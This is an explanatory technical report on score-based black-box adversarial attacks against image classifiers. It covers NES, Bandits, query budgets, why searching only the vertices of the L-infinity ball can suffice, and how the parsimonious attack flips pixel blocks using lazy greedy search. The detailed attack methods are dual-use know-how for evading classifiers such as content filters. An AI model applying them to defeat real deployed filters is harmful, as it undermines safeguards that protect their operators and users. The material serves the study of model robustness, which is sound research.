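# Vertex search and sign-flipping black-box attacks under L-infinity constraints

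## What does the attacker see, and how do NES and bandit attacks spend their queries?

An adversarial example is an image altered slightly so that a classifier, a program that sorts images into classes, misclassifies it. In a white-box attack the attacker has the model and can compute with its internals, while in a black-box attack the attacker can only submit images and read the model's outputs. Vertex search and sign-flipping attacks are black-box attacks that change every number in the image by the same fixed amount and choose only whether to raise or lower it. The family began with two papers, *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (Moon, An and Song, 2019) and *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, 2019), the second of which introduced SignHunter. Both papers compared their attacks with two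 older ones, NES and Bandits, which estimate how the model's error changes around the image and then alter the image to increase that error.

### The threat model

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers called pixel values, one for each colour of each pixel. Papers put these values on a scale of either 0 to 1 or 0 to 255. Most of these papers attack Inception v3, which takes images of 299 by 299 pixels in three colours, or 268,203 pixel values. It was trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

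For an image $x$ the model returns a probability $p_k(x)$ for every class $k$. The cross-entropy loss turns the probability of the true class $y$ into a penalty:

$$L(x, y) = -\log p_y(x)$$

A model that gives the true class a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1; at a probability of 0.01 the loss is about 4.6. The attacker wants the loss high, but the altered image $x'$ has to stay close to the original. Here "close" means inside the L-infinity ball, the set of all images in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than epsilon ($\epsilon$). An epsilon of 0.05 on the 0-to-1 scale, common for ImageNet, is just under 13 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. The attacker's problem is then

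$$\max_{x'} L(x', y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |x'_i - x_i| \le \epsilon \ \text{for every pixel value } i.$$

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated attacks on a given network as attempts to solve this one problem. They used the ball as a stand-in for "looks the same to a person" and conceded that better notions of similarity would be useful.

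The formula describes an untargeted attack, in which any wrong class counts as success. In a targeted attack, which is harder, the attacker picks the wrong class $t$ in advance and minimises $L(x', t)$ instead. Both attacks use the loss only to guide the search, and they stop as soon as the model's top class is wrong (untargeted) or is $t$ (targeted), even if the loss could still be improved.

This report mainly covers score-based attacks, in which the attacker sees the model's scores but not its gradients. Each query submits one image and gives the attacker one value of the loss. In label-only attacks, the attacker sees only the top class. Queries take time and often cost money. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) describes a commercial filter for indecent images that charged $2.40 per thousand predictions after the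 first 2,500, so an attack with a million queries would cost about $2,400. Researchers therefore limit the number of queries per image. This limit, called the query budget, is usually 10,000 for untargeted attacks on ImageNet.

### What an attacker with gradients would do

The gradient of the loss, written $\nabla_x L$, lists one slope per pixel value: how fast the loss rises as that value rises. An attacker who has it can use the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

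$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y))$$

Every pixel value moves by the full epsilon, up where the slope is positive and down where it is negative. If the loss were linear in the pixel values, no other image in the ball would have a higher loss. The method is exact for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. It is only an approximation for deep networks, but it can still do serious damage. With an epsilon of 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale, Goodfellow and colleagues made a neural network misread 89.4% of handwritten digits in a single step.

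Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ moves any pixel value that has left the ball back to its edge. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This suggests, but does not prove, that PGD does about as well as any gradient-based attack can, which is why black-box papers report PGD's success rate beside their own as a reference.

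### The price of a full gradient

Loss values alone can still reveal slopes. The directional derivative, the rate at which the loss changes when the image moves in a direction $v$, is roughly

$$D_v L(x) \approx \frac{L(x + \delta v) - L(x)}{\delta}$$

for a small $\delta$. This is the method of finite differences. If $v$ changes one pixel value and leaves the others alone, the result is one entry of the gradient, and going through all of them gives the whole. For Inception v3 this takes 268,203 queries, plus one for the unaltered image, as Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) reckoned in *Prior Convictions*, the paper that introduced Bandits. A more accurate version probes each pixel value on both sides and needs 536,406. Even the cheaper count is nearly 27 times the usual budget, and it buys one gradient. A PGD attack of 20 steps would need more than five million queries.

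An attack can often succeed with a poor gradient estimate. In the same paper, Ilyas and colleagues gave FGSM the correct sign for a random 20% of the pixel values and random signs for the rest, so about 60% of the signs were correct. With epsilon at 0.05 (0-to-1 scale), that single step fooled the classifier on more than 60% of 1,000 ImageNet images.

### How NES estimates a gradient

NES (natural evolution strategies) is a general method for climbing a function without its gradient, and Ilyas and colleagues turned it into an attack. It probes random directions that change all pixel values at once. Each direction $u_j$ is a list of random numbers from a normal distribution, and the attacker queries the image twice, shifted a little way along $u_j$ and the same distance the other way. With $m$ such mirrored pairs the estimate is

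$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{2m\sigma} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \left(L(x + \sigma u_j, y) - L(x - \sigma u_j, y)\right) u_j$$

where $\sigma$ sets the size of the shift. Each term is a finite difference along $u_j$, multiplied by $u_j$ itself. Directions that raise the loss add to the estimate, directions that lower it count in reverse, and the random parts tend to cancel.

Suppose an image has only two pixel values, and the attack uses $\sigma$ = 0.001 and two pairs of queries. The first direction is (1.2, −0.4), and the two losses are 0.5203 and 0.5197. Their difference, 0.0006, divided by $2\sigma$ gives a slope of 0.3. The second direction is (−0.5, 0.9), the losses are 0.5198 and 0.5202, and the slope is −0.2. The average of 0.3 × (1.2, −0.4) and −0.2 × (−0.5, 0.9) is (0.23, −0.15). The attack then makes a PGD step with this estimate in place of the gradient. It keeps only the signs, raises the first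 pixel value by the step size, lowers the second by the same amount, and clips both to the ball. This step used four queries, and the next begins with fresh random directions.

In the original attack on Inception v3, each gradient estimate took 50 queries, or 25 pairs, and each step moved every pixel value by 0.01 on the 0-to-1 scale, so 10,000 queries allowed 200 steps. With only 25 random directions in a space of 268,203 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is about the square root of 25/268,203, or 0.01, which means the two are nearly at right angles. Barely more than half the signs are correct, far fewer than in the coin-flip experiment, so each step tends only slightly uphill and the attack needs many of them. *NATTACK* (2019), which presents a rival attack, reports that the performance of NES varied from network to network and attributes this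 to networks whose loss is not smooth enough for a stable estimate.

### What Bandits adds

Ilyas and colleagues argue in the Bandits paper that no method can do better than NES with the same number of queries if the gradient could be anything. They proved that when queries are few and dimensions many, the NES estimate approaches the estimate from least squares, a standard statistical method that is optimal when the gradient is arbitrary. For 100 queries and 300,000 dimensions, however, the paper's bound on the gap between the two methods is 1.25 times the squared length of the gradient, which is uninformative because the gap can never exceed the squared length itself. The argument is still useful because gradients of image classifiers are not arbitrary, and an attacker who knows something about them beforehand (a prior) can save queries.

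Bandits uses two such priors. The first is that the gradient changes slowly during an attack. Along the path of NES attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, gradients at successive steps had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, where 1 means the same direction. NES makes little use of this because it builds each estimate from scratch, although a momentum term, which mixes in earlier steps, recovers some of the benefit. The second prior is that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradient values, so an attacker can divide the image into square tiles and estimate one value per tile and colour channel. Tiles of 6 by 6 pixels reduce the number of values to estimate from 268,203 to about 7,500.

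The name comes from bandit optimisation, in which a player chooses an action each round and learns only what that action cost. The attack keeps a running estimate $v$ of the gradient's direction, with one entry per tile and colour, each between −1 and 1. A round begins with a random direction $u$ and two queries, one with the image shifted along $v + \delta u$ and one with it shifted along $v - \delta u$, each scaled by a small probe length $\zeta$. The difference between the two losses shows whether leaning $v$ towards $u$ would make it a better guide uphill:

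$$\Delta = \frac{L(x + \zeta(v + \delta u), y) - L(x + \zeta(v - \delta u), y)}{\delta \zeta} \, u$$

The attack then corrects $v$. For L-infinity attacks, it treats each entry as a probability, $p = (v + 1)/2$, that the slope is positive, and multiplies the odds $p/(1-p)$ by $e^{2\eta\Delta}$, where $\eta$ is a learning rate. This update keeps every entry between −1 and 1. The attack then moves the image a small step along the signs of $v$, clips it to the ball as in PGD, and carries $v$ over to the next round.

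NES uses 50 or 100 queries to estimate the gradient, takes one step with that estimate, and then starts a new one. Bandits changes the image after every two queries and averages out the noise by carrying its gradient estimate from step to step.

### Settings to tune

The table lists settings for both attacks. It gives the values from the two original papers for L-infinity attacks on ImageNet, and the values that Moon and colleagues tried when they tuned both attacks for CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes. All values are for the 0-to-1 scale.

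| Attack | Setting | Original value, ImageNet | Values tried, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | Size of the random shift, σ | 0.001 | 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 |
| NES | Queries per estimate | 50 | 50, 100, 200 |
| NES | Step size | 0.01 | 0.001, 0.005, 0.01 |
| NES | Momentum | – | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 |
| Bandits | Step size of the image | 0.01 | 0.001, 0.005, 0.01 |
| Bandits | Learning rate of the running estimate, η | 100 | 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10, 100 |
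| Bandits | Exploration, δ | 1 | 0.01, 0.1, 1 |
| Bandits | Probe length, ζ | 0.1 | 0.01, 0.1, 1 |
| Bandits | Tile side | 6 pixels | – |

That is 135 combinations for each attack. Good values also do not transfer well between datasets or implementations. Moon and colleagues settled on a Bandits learning rate of 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and 100 for ImageNet. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly found that the published settings worked poorly in their software, re-tuned every rival attack on an artificial loss function, and arrived at 0.0001 for ImageNet. An attacker facing an unknown model would have to use queries for such tuning, or tune on a substitute model and hope the settings transfer. The published query counts do not include tuning.

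### Counting queries

Most papers report the success rate, which is the share of attacked images that the model misclassifies within the budget, and the mean and median number of queries. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a large comparison of black-box attacks, uses the same measures. The means are hard to compare across attacks because papers usually average only over the images on which an attack succeeds, and that set differs from one attack to another.

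Suppose two attacks try the same five images with a budget of 10,000 queries. The numbers are invented.

| Image | Weaker attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 100 |
| 2 | 400 | 200 |
| 3 | 600 | 300 |
| 4 | fails | 4,000 |
| 5 | fails | 8,000 |
| Success rate | 60% | 100% |
| Mean over successes | 400 | 2,520 |
| Median over successes | 400 | 300 |

The stronger attack needs half as many queries on every image that both attacks can break, but its mean query count is six times as high because it includes two hard images that only the stronger attack breaks. The median avoids this problem here, but only because the hard images are a minority of the successes.

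This happens with real attacks too. A version of Bandits without tiles looked slightly worse than NES, averaging 1,781 queries to 1,735, but it failed about half as often. On the images that NES could break, it averaged 1,214. Zheng and colleagues also found images on which every attack they tested needed a great many queries or failed.

Two corrections are in use. Moon and colleagues add a mean over only the images that NES broke, which compares attacks on the same images but leaves out the hard ones. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly count every failure as having used the full budget. In the invented example, this gives 4,240 queries per image for the weaker attack and 2,520 for the stronger. That ranks the attacks correctly, but the size of the gap depends on the budget the experimenter chose.

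## Why might it be enough to search only the vertices of the perturbation ball?

NES and Bandits spend their queries on estimating slopes, and then each step they take keeps only the signs. Moon and colleagues leave out the slopes and search for the signs directly. Their attack considers only the vertices of the L-infinity ball, the images in which every pixel value differs from the original by exactly plus or minus epsilon. A sign vector $s$, a list of +1s and −1s with one entry per pixel value, names each vertex, and the attacker's problem becomes

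$$\max_{s \in \{-1,+1\}^n} L(x + \epsilon s, y)$$

where $n$ is the number of pixel values. In a targeted attack, $-L(x + \epsilon s, t)$ takes the place of the loss.

This version has no step size or probe length to tune. Every query also submits an image with the full allowed perturbation, which may already fool the model, whereas a NES probe shifts the image only slightly to measure a slope. The drawback is that the search excludes every image between the vertices. There are still too many vertices to try one by one, since for Inception v3 their number, $2^n$, has more than 80,000 digits.

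### Linear losses

The case for the restriction starts from the approximation behind FGSM. Close to the original image, the loss is roughly a linear function of the changes:

$$L(x', y) \approx L(x, y) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i \, (x'_i - x_i)$$

Here $g_i$ is the slope of the loss for pixel value $i$, measured at the original image. The first term is fixed, so the attacker has to maximise the sum while keeping every change between $-\epsilon$ and $+\epsilon$. This is a linear program because the objective and the limits are both linear. The limits enclose a box, the L-infinity ball, and a linear program over a bounded region like this always has an optimal solution at a vertex.

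In a box, each pixel value has its own term in the sum and its own limits, so the attacker can treat it separately from the others. The attacker changes the value by $+\epsilon$ if its slope is positive and by $-\epsilon$ if its slope is negative. If the slope is zero, the change makes no difference, so either extreme will do. The total gain is $\epsilon$ times the sum of the slopes' absolute values.

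Suppose an image has two pixel values with slopes 0.3 and −0.2, and epsilon is 0.05 on the 0-to-1 scale. The approximate gains at the four vertices are:

| Change to first value | Change to second value | Gain in loss |
|---|---|---|
| +0.05 | +0.05 | 0.005 |
| +0.05 | −0.05 | 0.025 |
| −0.05 | +0.05 | −0.025 |
| −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.005 |

No image elsewhere in the box gains more than 0.025. The best vertex is the FGSM image. Moon and colleagues therefore interpret FGSM as the exact solution of this linear program, and PGD as a series of such programs, each using the gradient at the current image. Each PGD program has a smaller box because a PGD step moves by less than epsilon. A black-box attacker doesn't know the slopes and so can't write down the program, but can still look for its solution among the vertices.

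### Convex losses

Searching only the vertices also works when the loss is convex but not linear. A function is convex if a straight line drawn between any two points of its graph never passes below the graph. In one variable, a convex function on an interval reaches its maximum at one of the ends.

The same holds for a box in any number of dimensions. From any image in the box, we can hold all pixel values but one fixed and move that one to whichever end of its range gives the higher loss. By convexity, the loss can't fall. Repeating this for each of the $n$ pixel values gives a vertex whose loss is at least as high as the starting image's. If we start from an image with the highest loss in the box, the resulting vertex must have the same loss.

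For any linear classifier, cross-entropy loss is convex in the pixel values, so some vertex of the box maximizes it. FGSM finds that vertex when there are two classes, but with more classes the slopes can change sign across the box, so FGSM may pick the wrong vertex.

This guarantee doesn't extend to targeted attacks, which try to make $L(x', t)$ small, because a convex function can have its minimum anywhere in the box. For example, a linear classifier might sort a single pixel value into dark, grey and light. If the pixel is dark, the target is grey, and epsilon is large enough to carry the pixel past grey into light, then one vertex is dark and the other is light, and only a smaller change reaches the target. For targeted attacks, the case for searching only the vertices therefore depends only on the linear approximation.

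### Clipped pixel values and the L2 ball

A valid image has no pixel values below 0 or above 1, so an attack has to clip its changes. With an epsilon of 0.05, a pixel value of 0.98 can fall to 0.93 but can rise only to 1. For a pure white pixel value, already at 1, a sign of +1 means no change at all. The allowed images still form a box:

$$\max(0, x_i - \epsilon) \le x'_i \le \min(1, x_i + \epsilon)$$

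Both arguments therefore still hold after clipping. Each pixel value still has two extremes, but if the original value is near black or white, one of them is less than epsilon away from it.

The argument for searching only vertices doesn't carry over to attacks with an L2 limit, which bounds the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Every point on the surface of the L2 ball is an extreme point, so there is no finite list of corners to search. For a linear loss, the best change is proportional to the slope, so pixel values with steeper slopes should get more of the budget. A sign vector scaled to fit the limit changes every pixel value by the same amount, $\epsilon/\sqrt{n}$.

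Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly work this out for MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images with 28 by 28, or 784, pixels, each valued from 0 to 1. Spread evenly, their L2 bound of 3 lets each pixel change by 3/28, or about 0.1, a third of the 0.3 they allow in L-infinity attacks on the same images. An attack such as NES could instead change only ten pixels, each by 0.9, within the same L2 bound.

How much the even spread costs depends on the slopes. If the loss is linear, the best sign vector achieves this fraction of the best possible L2 gain:

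$$\frac{\sum_i |g_i|}{\sqrt{n} \, \sqrt{\sum_i g_i^2}}$$

The fraction is 1 if all slopes are equally steep, about 0.8 if they follow a bell curve around zero, and 1/28 on MNIST if only one pixel matters. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly found that the sizes of the slopes in their networks were concentrated rather than spread widely, so the fraction is probably nearer the high end of this range in practice. Even so, their sign-based attack performed worse under L2 than under L-infinity, as they expected.

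### A loss that peaks inside the ball

The loss of a deep network is neither linear nor convex, and its highest point can lie well inside the box. One pixel value is enough to show this. Let $d$ be the change to it, with an epsilon of 0.05 on the 0-to-1 scale, and suppose there are two classes. The true class leads the other by a score of

$$m(d) = 100 \, |d - 0.02| - 1$$

The classifier is wrong when $m$ is negative, which happens when $d$ lies between 0.01 and 0.03. The probability of the true class is $1/(1 + e^{-m})$.

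| Change $d$ | Lead of true class | Probability of true class | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 (vertex) | 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 |
| 0 (original) | 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 0.02 | −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| +0.05 (vertex) | 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 |

Both vertices fail, and both have a lower loss than the original image. FGSM fails too, because the slope of the loss at the original image is positive, so the full step goes to +0.05 and jumps over the misclassified interval. PGD with steps of 0.01 reaches 0.02 on its second step and succeeds.

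With many pixel values, a vertex can produce an average change between the two extremes. Suppose the classifier applies the same formula to the average change over 1,000 pixel values. Raising 700 of them by 0.05 and lowering the other 300 by 0.05 gives an average change of exactly 0.02, so this vertex fools the classifier even though no single pixel value has moved by 0.02. A real network responds to the pattern of the changes as well as their average, so it may not be fooled. Still, vertices are likely to work better on images than the one-dimensional case suggests.

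In *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020) proved a partial result for networks with a single hidden layer of ReLUs, units that pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero. They showed that some optimal perturbation uses the full epsilon, which puts it on the surface of the ball but not necessarily at a vertex. This holds if the network has fewer hidden units than the image has pixel values, or if the image itself is at least as large as epsilon in the norm that limits the attack. Under L-infinity, the second condition only requires one pixel value of epsilon or more, which nearly every image has.

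The second case holds because these networks have no bias terms, the constants that most networks add before each ReLU. Without them, multiplying an image by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. From any image inside the ball, the attacker can therefore brighten or darken the whole picture, whichever doesn't hurt the attack, until it reaches the boundary. The theorem doesn't cover the one-pixel counterexample, which needs bias terms, or most real networks, which have them.

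The theorem is also about the boundary, which under L-infinity is much larger than the set of vertices. An image is on the boundary if even one pixel value has changed by the full epsilon. For an Inception v3 input, the other 268,202 values could be anywhere in their allowed ranges.

In *Yet Another but More Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attack*, Meunier, Atif and Teytaud (2019) also expected the best images to lie on or near the boundary, though they offered no proof. One version of their attack writes the altered image as $x + \epsilon \tanh(\tau)$. Since tanh stays strictly between −1 and 1, the attacker can search over all values of $\tau$ without leaving the ball. An image on the boundary corresponds to an infinite $\tau$, so they favoured search methods that can quickly lengthen their steps.

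They also expected, based on intuition and the state of the art in optimisation, that searching only the vertices would suit moderate query budgets, while attacks that need high precision would do better searching the whole ball. Their vertex-only version was quick on easy images but succeeded less often than their best continuous version. However, the attack of Moon and colleagues, which also stays at the vertices, succeeded more often than that continuous version in the same tests.

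### Where PGD ends up

Moon and colleagues supported the restriction with an experiment. They ran PGD to convergence against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, with an epsilon of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, and plotted how far each pixel value had moved. They found that most of the changes were −8 or +8, and they report similar results on ImageNet.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because PGD uses only the signs of the slopes and can therefore push a pixel value to the boundary even if it has almost no effect on the loss. Moon and colleagues used a step of 2 when they measured PGD's success rate on this network. With that step, a pixel value reaches the boundary after four steps in the same direction, and it stays there until its slope changes sign. So the plot doesn't show which pixel values need an extreme change and which are at the boundary only because of how PGD takes steps.

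The drift only partly explains why most changes finish at −8 or +8. If the signs of the slopes were random, a pixel value moving in steps of 2 would wander among nine positions from −8 to +8 and spend only two ninths of its time at the two ends. For most changes to finish there, the slopes must keep their signs over much of the range, roughly as the linear approximation predicts.

The plot also counts pixel values, not whole images. An altered image with 95% of its changes at the extremes isn't a vertex, and checking whether it still fools the network after the remaining 5% are rounded would take another query. (Some of those changes may already be at their limit, if clipping stopped them short of 8.) Greedy search over vertices alone generally did about as well as PGD in a comparison of losses on the same network, which is more direct support.

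Olivier and Raj (2022) later relied on the same observation in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?* They measure robustness by fixing a random vertex and counting how many pixel values an attacker must be free to change before an attack succeeds. They define the measure over vertices only, "with little cost of generality", because strong attacks such as PGD nearly always use their whole budget. This suggests that the assumption is widely shared, but they don't test it separately.

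### Networks with weak points inside the ball

Some real networks behave like the one-pixel example. They come from single-step adversarial training, a defence in which the network learns from FGSM images because they take less compute to generate than PGD ones. Partway through training, such a network can suddenly lose all its resistance to PGD while becoming almost perfect against FGSM, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting. *Fast is better than free* (2020) attributes this failure to plain FGSM training changing every pixel value by $-\epsilon$, 0 or $+\epsilon$, which makes the network robust at those values only.

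In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, Kim, Lee and Lee (2021) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with an epsilon of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale and tested 100 points on the line from each original image to its FGSM vertex. In one example, the network classified a dog image correctly before the attack and after the full step, but misclassified it after a shorter step in the same direction. They then measured how common this was among images that the network classified correctly at both ends of the line.

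In a network trained with a single-step method, such images first appeared at the 22nd epoch (an epoch is one pass through the training data), when the network's resistance to PGD also collapsed. They disappeared between the 45th and 72nd epochs and the resistance returned, but the network then overfitted again permanently. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports the same reversal from attacks at 20%, 60% and 100% of the FGSM step. Longer steps did more damage while the network was robust, but shorter steps did more after the collapse.

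On these networks, Kim and colleagues found that the average size of PGD's changes shrank once overfitting set in, so PGD can stop short of the boundary when the weak points are inside. This makes the endpoints that Moon and colleagues observed somewhat more informative, since PGD's bias towards the boundary evidently doesn't always take it there.

The danger for vertex search seems limited to badly trained networks. Kim and colleagues found no such images at any point in the training of two networks that learned from multi-step attacks. The CIFAR-10 network in Moon and colleagues' experiment was also trained this way. Even on an overfitted network, the test covers only one line through the ball, so another vertex might fool the network when the FGSM vertex does not.

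### Do the vertices suffice?

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly leave open whether searching only the vertices is enough and, if it is, how to search them efficiently. Their best evidence that it is enough comes from an undefended MNIST network, attacked with an epsilon of 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale. SignHunter fooled the network on all 1,000 images, trying an average of about 12 vertices per image out of $2^{784}$, or roughly $10^{236}$. Vertices that fool this network must be either very common or easy to find. But 0.3 is a large change, and undefended networks are the easiest to attack.

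SignHunter may leave the vertices after a restart, and in attacks on a defended MNIST network they saw the loss dip at about that point. So they also asked whether SignHunter would do better if it always stayed on the vertices.

A successful vertex attack shows that a fooling vertex exists for that image, but a failed attack doesn't show that none exists. The search may have missed one within its budget, and $2^n$ vertices are too many to check exhaustively. If PGD fools the model on the same image, that settles the question only if PGD ended at a vertex.

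## How does the parsimonious attack decide which blocks to flip?

The attack of Moon and colleagues starts at one vertex and moves to others by flipping signs, keeping a flip only if it raises the loss. It first flips large square blocks of pixel values, then smaller ones if the model still classifies the image correctly. Each flip can change how much every other flip would raise the loss, and remeasuring them all after each flip would use up the query budget.

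### Choosing a set of blocks

The pixel values that go up by epsilon identify a vertex, so Moon and colleagues treat the attack as choosing a set of pixel values. To keep the number of choices small, they group the values into blocks, each a square of neighbouring pixels in one colour channel. A flip might therefore change the red values in the top left corner without changing the green and blue values there.

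Let $V$ be the set of all blocks and $S$ the set of blocks that currently get plus epsilon. All other blocks get minus epsilon. The attacker wants the set $S$ that maximises

$$F(S) = f\left(x + \epsilon \sum_{b \in S} e_b - \epsilon \sum_{b \notin S} e_b\right)$$

where $e_b$ is a list with a 1 for every pixel value in block $b$ and a 0 everywhere else. Here $f$ is the loss, or its targeted counterpart. One query gives one value of $F$. The attack begins with $S$ empty, which means that its first image is the original with every pixel value lowered by epsilon.

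The marginal gain of a block is the change in $F$ when that block alone flips. For a block outside $S$, it is the gain from insertion:

$$\Delta(b \mid S) = F(S \cup \{b\}) - F(S)$$

For a block already in $S$, it is the gain from deletion:

$$\Delta^-(b \mid S) = F(S \setminus \{b\}) - F(S)$$

The attacker already knows $F(S)$, so each gain costs one query.

The parsimonious attack flips blocks one at a time and measures each flip against the current signs of all the other blocks, because in a real network the gain from one flip depends on those signs. Two blocks may each raise the loss when flipped alone but lower it when flipped together. If the loss were linear, the gain from inserting a block would be $2\epsilon$ times the sum of the slopes inside it, because the flip moves each pixel's perturbation from $-\epsilon$ to $+\epsilon$. The attacker could then measure every block once and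 flip all those with a positive gain.

### Greedy insertion and deletion

Plain greedy insertion measures the gain of every block outside $S$, inserts the block with the largest gain, and then measures the remaining blocks again. It stops when no block has a positive gain. Greedy deletion does the same in reverse, removing blocks from $S$ as long as a removal raises $F$. Deletion is useful because a block that raised $F$ when it was inserted can lower it once other blocks are in $S$. A full local search alternates insertion and deletion until neither raises $F$.

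This takes far too many queries for a black-box attack. Suppose there are 192 blocks, the number Moon and colleagues start with, and insertion ends with half of them in $S$. The first round takes 192 queries, the second 191, and so on down to 96 in the last round, when no remaining block gives a positive gain. A single insertion pass therefore takes 13,968 queries, while the usual budget for the whole attack is 10,000.

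### Lazy evaluation

Moon and colleagues reduce the number of queries with lazy evaluation, a technique Minoux published in 1978 for speeding up greedy algorithms. It relies on the assumption that a block's gain can only shrink as $S$ grows. A gain measured earlier is then an upper bound on the block's current gain, so a block needs no new query if its earlier gain is too low for it to be chosen.

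The attack stores the old gains in a max-heap, a data structure that always gives quick access to its largest entry. Insertion works as follows:

1. Measure the gain of every block outside $S$ and put the results in the heap.
2. Take out the block with the largest stored gain and measure its gain again.
3. If the new gain is positive and larger than every gain still in the heap, insert the block into $S$.
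4. If the new gain is the largest but isn't positive, stop.
5. If another block has a larger stored gain, put the measured block back with its new gain.
6. Return to step 2.

In an invented example with four blocks, the loss is 0.40 when all of them are at minus epsilon. The initial gains are 0.60 for block A, 0.50 for B, 0.45 for C and 0.05 for D. Block A's effect overlaps with those of the other blocks, so once A is in $S$, the gain falls by 0.40 for B, 0.25 for C and 0.10 for D. Blocks B, C and D don't affect one another's gains.

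| Block at the top | Stored gain | Current gain | Next gain in the heap | Result | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 (B) | Insert A | 1.00 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.45 (C) | Put B back | 1.00 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.10 (B) | Insert C | 1.20 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 (D) | Insert B | 1.30 |
| D | 0.05 | −0.05 | – | Stop | 1.30 |

Block A needs no second query because nothing has changed since its first one. The published pseudocode would make that query anyway, but an implementation can easily skip it. The pass therefore takes eight queries, four for the first gains and four for the later rows. Plain greedy search makes the same insertions in the same order but takes 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 queries. The two extra queries are both on D, whose old gain of 0.05 was too low to require a new query while B and C were ahead of it.

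The saving grows quickly with the number of blocks. With 192 blocks and 96 insertions, plain greedy search needs 13,968 queries, while lazy evaluation needs only about 288 if the block at the top of the heap always keeps its place. In the worst case, lazy evaluation saves nothing. Moon and colleagues cite speed-ups of several orders of magnitude from other applications, but they don't measure the saving in their own attack. For attackers who need a firm limit on evaluations, they mention stochastic greedy search, where the number of evaluations grows only in proportion to the number of blocks.

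The assumption that gains only shrink, called submodularity, doesn't hold exactly for neural networks. If a block's gain has grown since its last measurement, the heap still lists it under the old, lower value, and the attack may miss a good flip. It still avoids bad flips, because it measures each block again just before inserting it. As long as the model returns the same output for the same image, the loss never falls during insertion or deletion.

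### What deletion adds

Deletion uses a second heap, which holds the gain from removing each block in $S$. In the example, $S$ now contains A, B and C, and the loss is 1.30. Removing B would lower the loss by 0.10 and removing C would lower it by 0.20, but removing A would raise it by 0.05. The attack therefore deletes A, even though A was the best single flip at the start, and the loss rises to 1.35 with only B and C flipped.

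It then measures B and C again. Removing either one would now lower the objective much more, by 0.50 for B and 0.45 for C, so deletion stops. If gains can only shrink, these last two queries were unnecessary, because both stored gains were already negative.

The attack also misses a useful flip in this example. Block D was harmful only in combination with A, so with A removed, inserting D would raise the loss to 1.40, the highest value for any subset of the four blocks. A second insertion pass would find this flip, but Moon and colleagues allow only one insertion pass and one deletion pass per block size to save queries, so the attack cannot reconsider D until it moves to smaller blocks.

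After the two passes, the algorithm compares $F(S)$ with $F(V \setminus S)$, the value it would get by reversing every sign, and keeps the better set. In the example, the reversed set contains A and D and has a loss of only 0.95. The algorithm checks both sets because the approximation bound for local search applies to the better of the two, which could be either one.

The reversed set should seldom have a higher loss than the set the search found. If the loss is roughly linear, the losses at two opposite vertices average to about the loss of the original image, so reversing the signs would help only if the search had ended with a lower loss than the original image's. Moon and colleagues mention insertion and removal, but not this comparison, when they describe running the attack in small batches of blocks.

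### From large blocks to small ones

After finishing with one block size, the attack splits every block into four blocks of half the side length. The new blocks keep the sign of the old one, so the split doesn't change the image. The attack then runs insertion and deletion again on the smaller blocks. In this round $S$ is no longer empty, and the deletion heap includes many blocks inserted at the previous size.

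A large block is a good unit if the slopes inside it mostly have the same sign. They often do, as with the tiles in Bandits, but some will differ, and the block's gain depends only on their sum. Suppose the slopes in the four quarters of a block sum to 5, 4, −3 and −2 respectively. The total is 4, so under the linear approximation the whole block should get plus epsilon, which contributes $4\epsilon$ to the loss. After the attack splits the block, deletion can turn the third and fourth quarters back to minus epsilon, which raises the contribution to $14\epsilon$.

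Large blocks can therefore miss most of the possible gain, but searching them takes fewer queries. A single query tests the sign of more than a thousand pixel values, and if large blocks are enough to fool the model, the attack skips the finer search. Moon and colleagues note that most of their attacks end early and rarely reach very small blocks.

### Settings in practice

On CIFAR-10, the attack starts with blocks of 4 by 4 pixels, which gives 8 × 8 blocks in each of three colours, or 192 in all. Inception v3's images are 299 pixels wide, which can't be halved evenly, so on ImageNet Moon and colleagues build the perturbation on a 256 by 256 grid and start with 32 by 32 blocks, which again gives 192. They then stretch the grid to 299 by 299 with nearest-neighbour interpolation, which copies values without blending them, so every change is still plus or minus epsilon and the image stays at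 a vertex.

A small side effect of the stretching is that some neighbouring pixels always share a sign, because the grid has 196,608 values for the three colours together but the image has 268,203. Even with unlimited queries, the attack couldn't reach every vertex on ImageNet.

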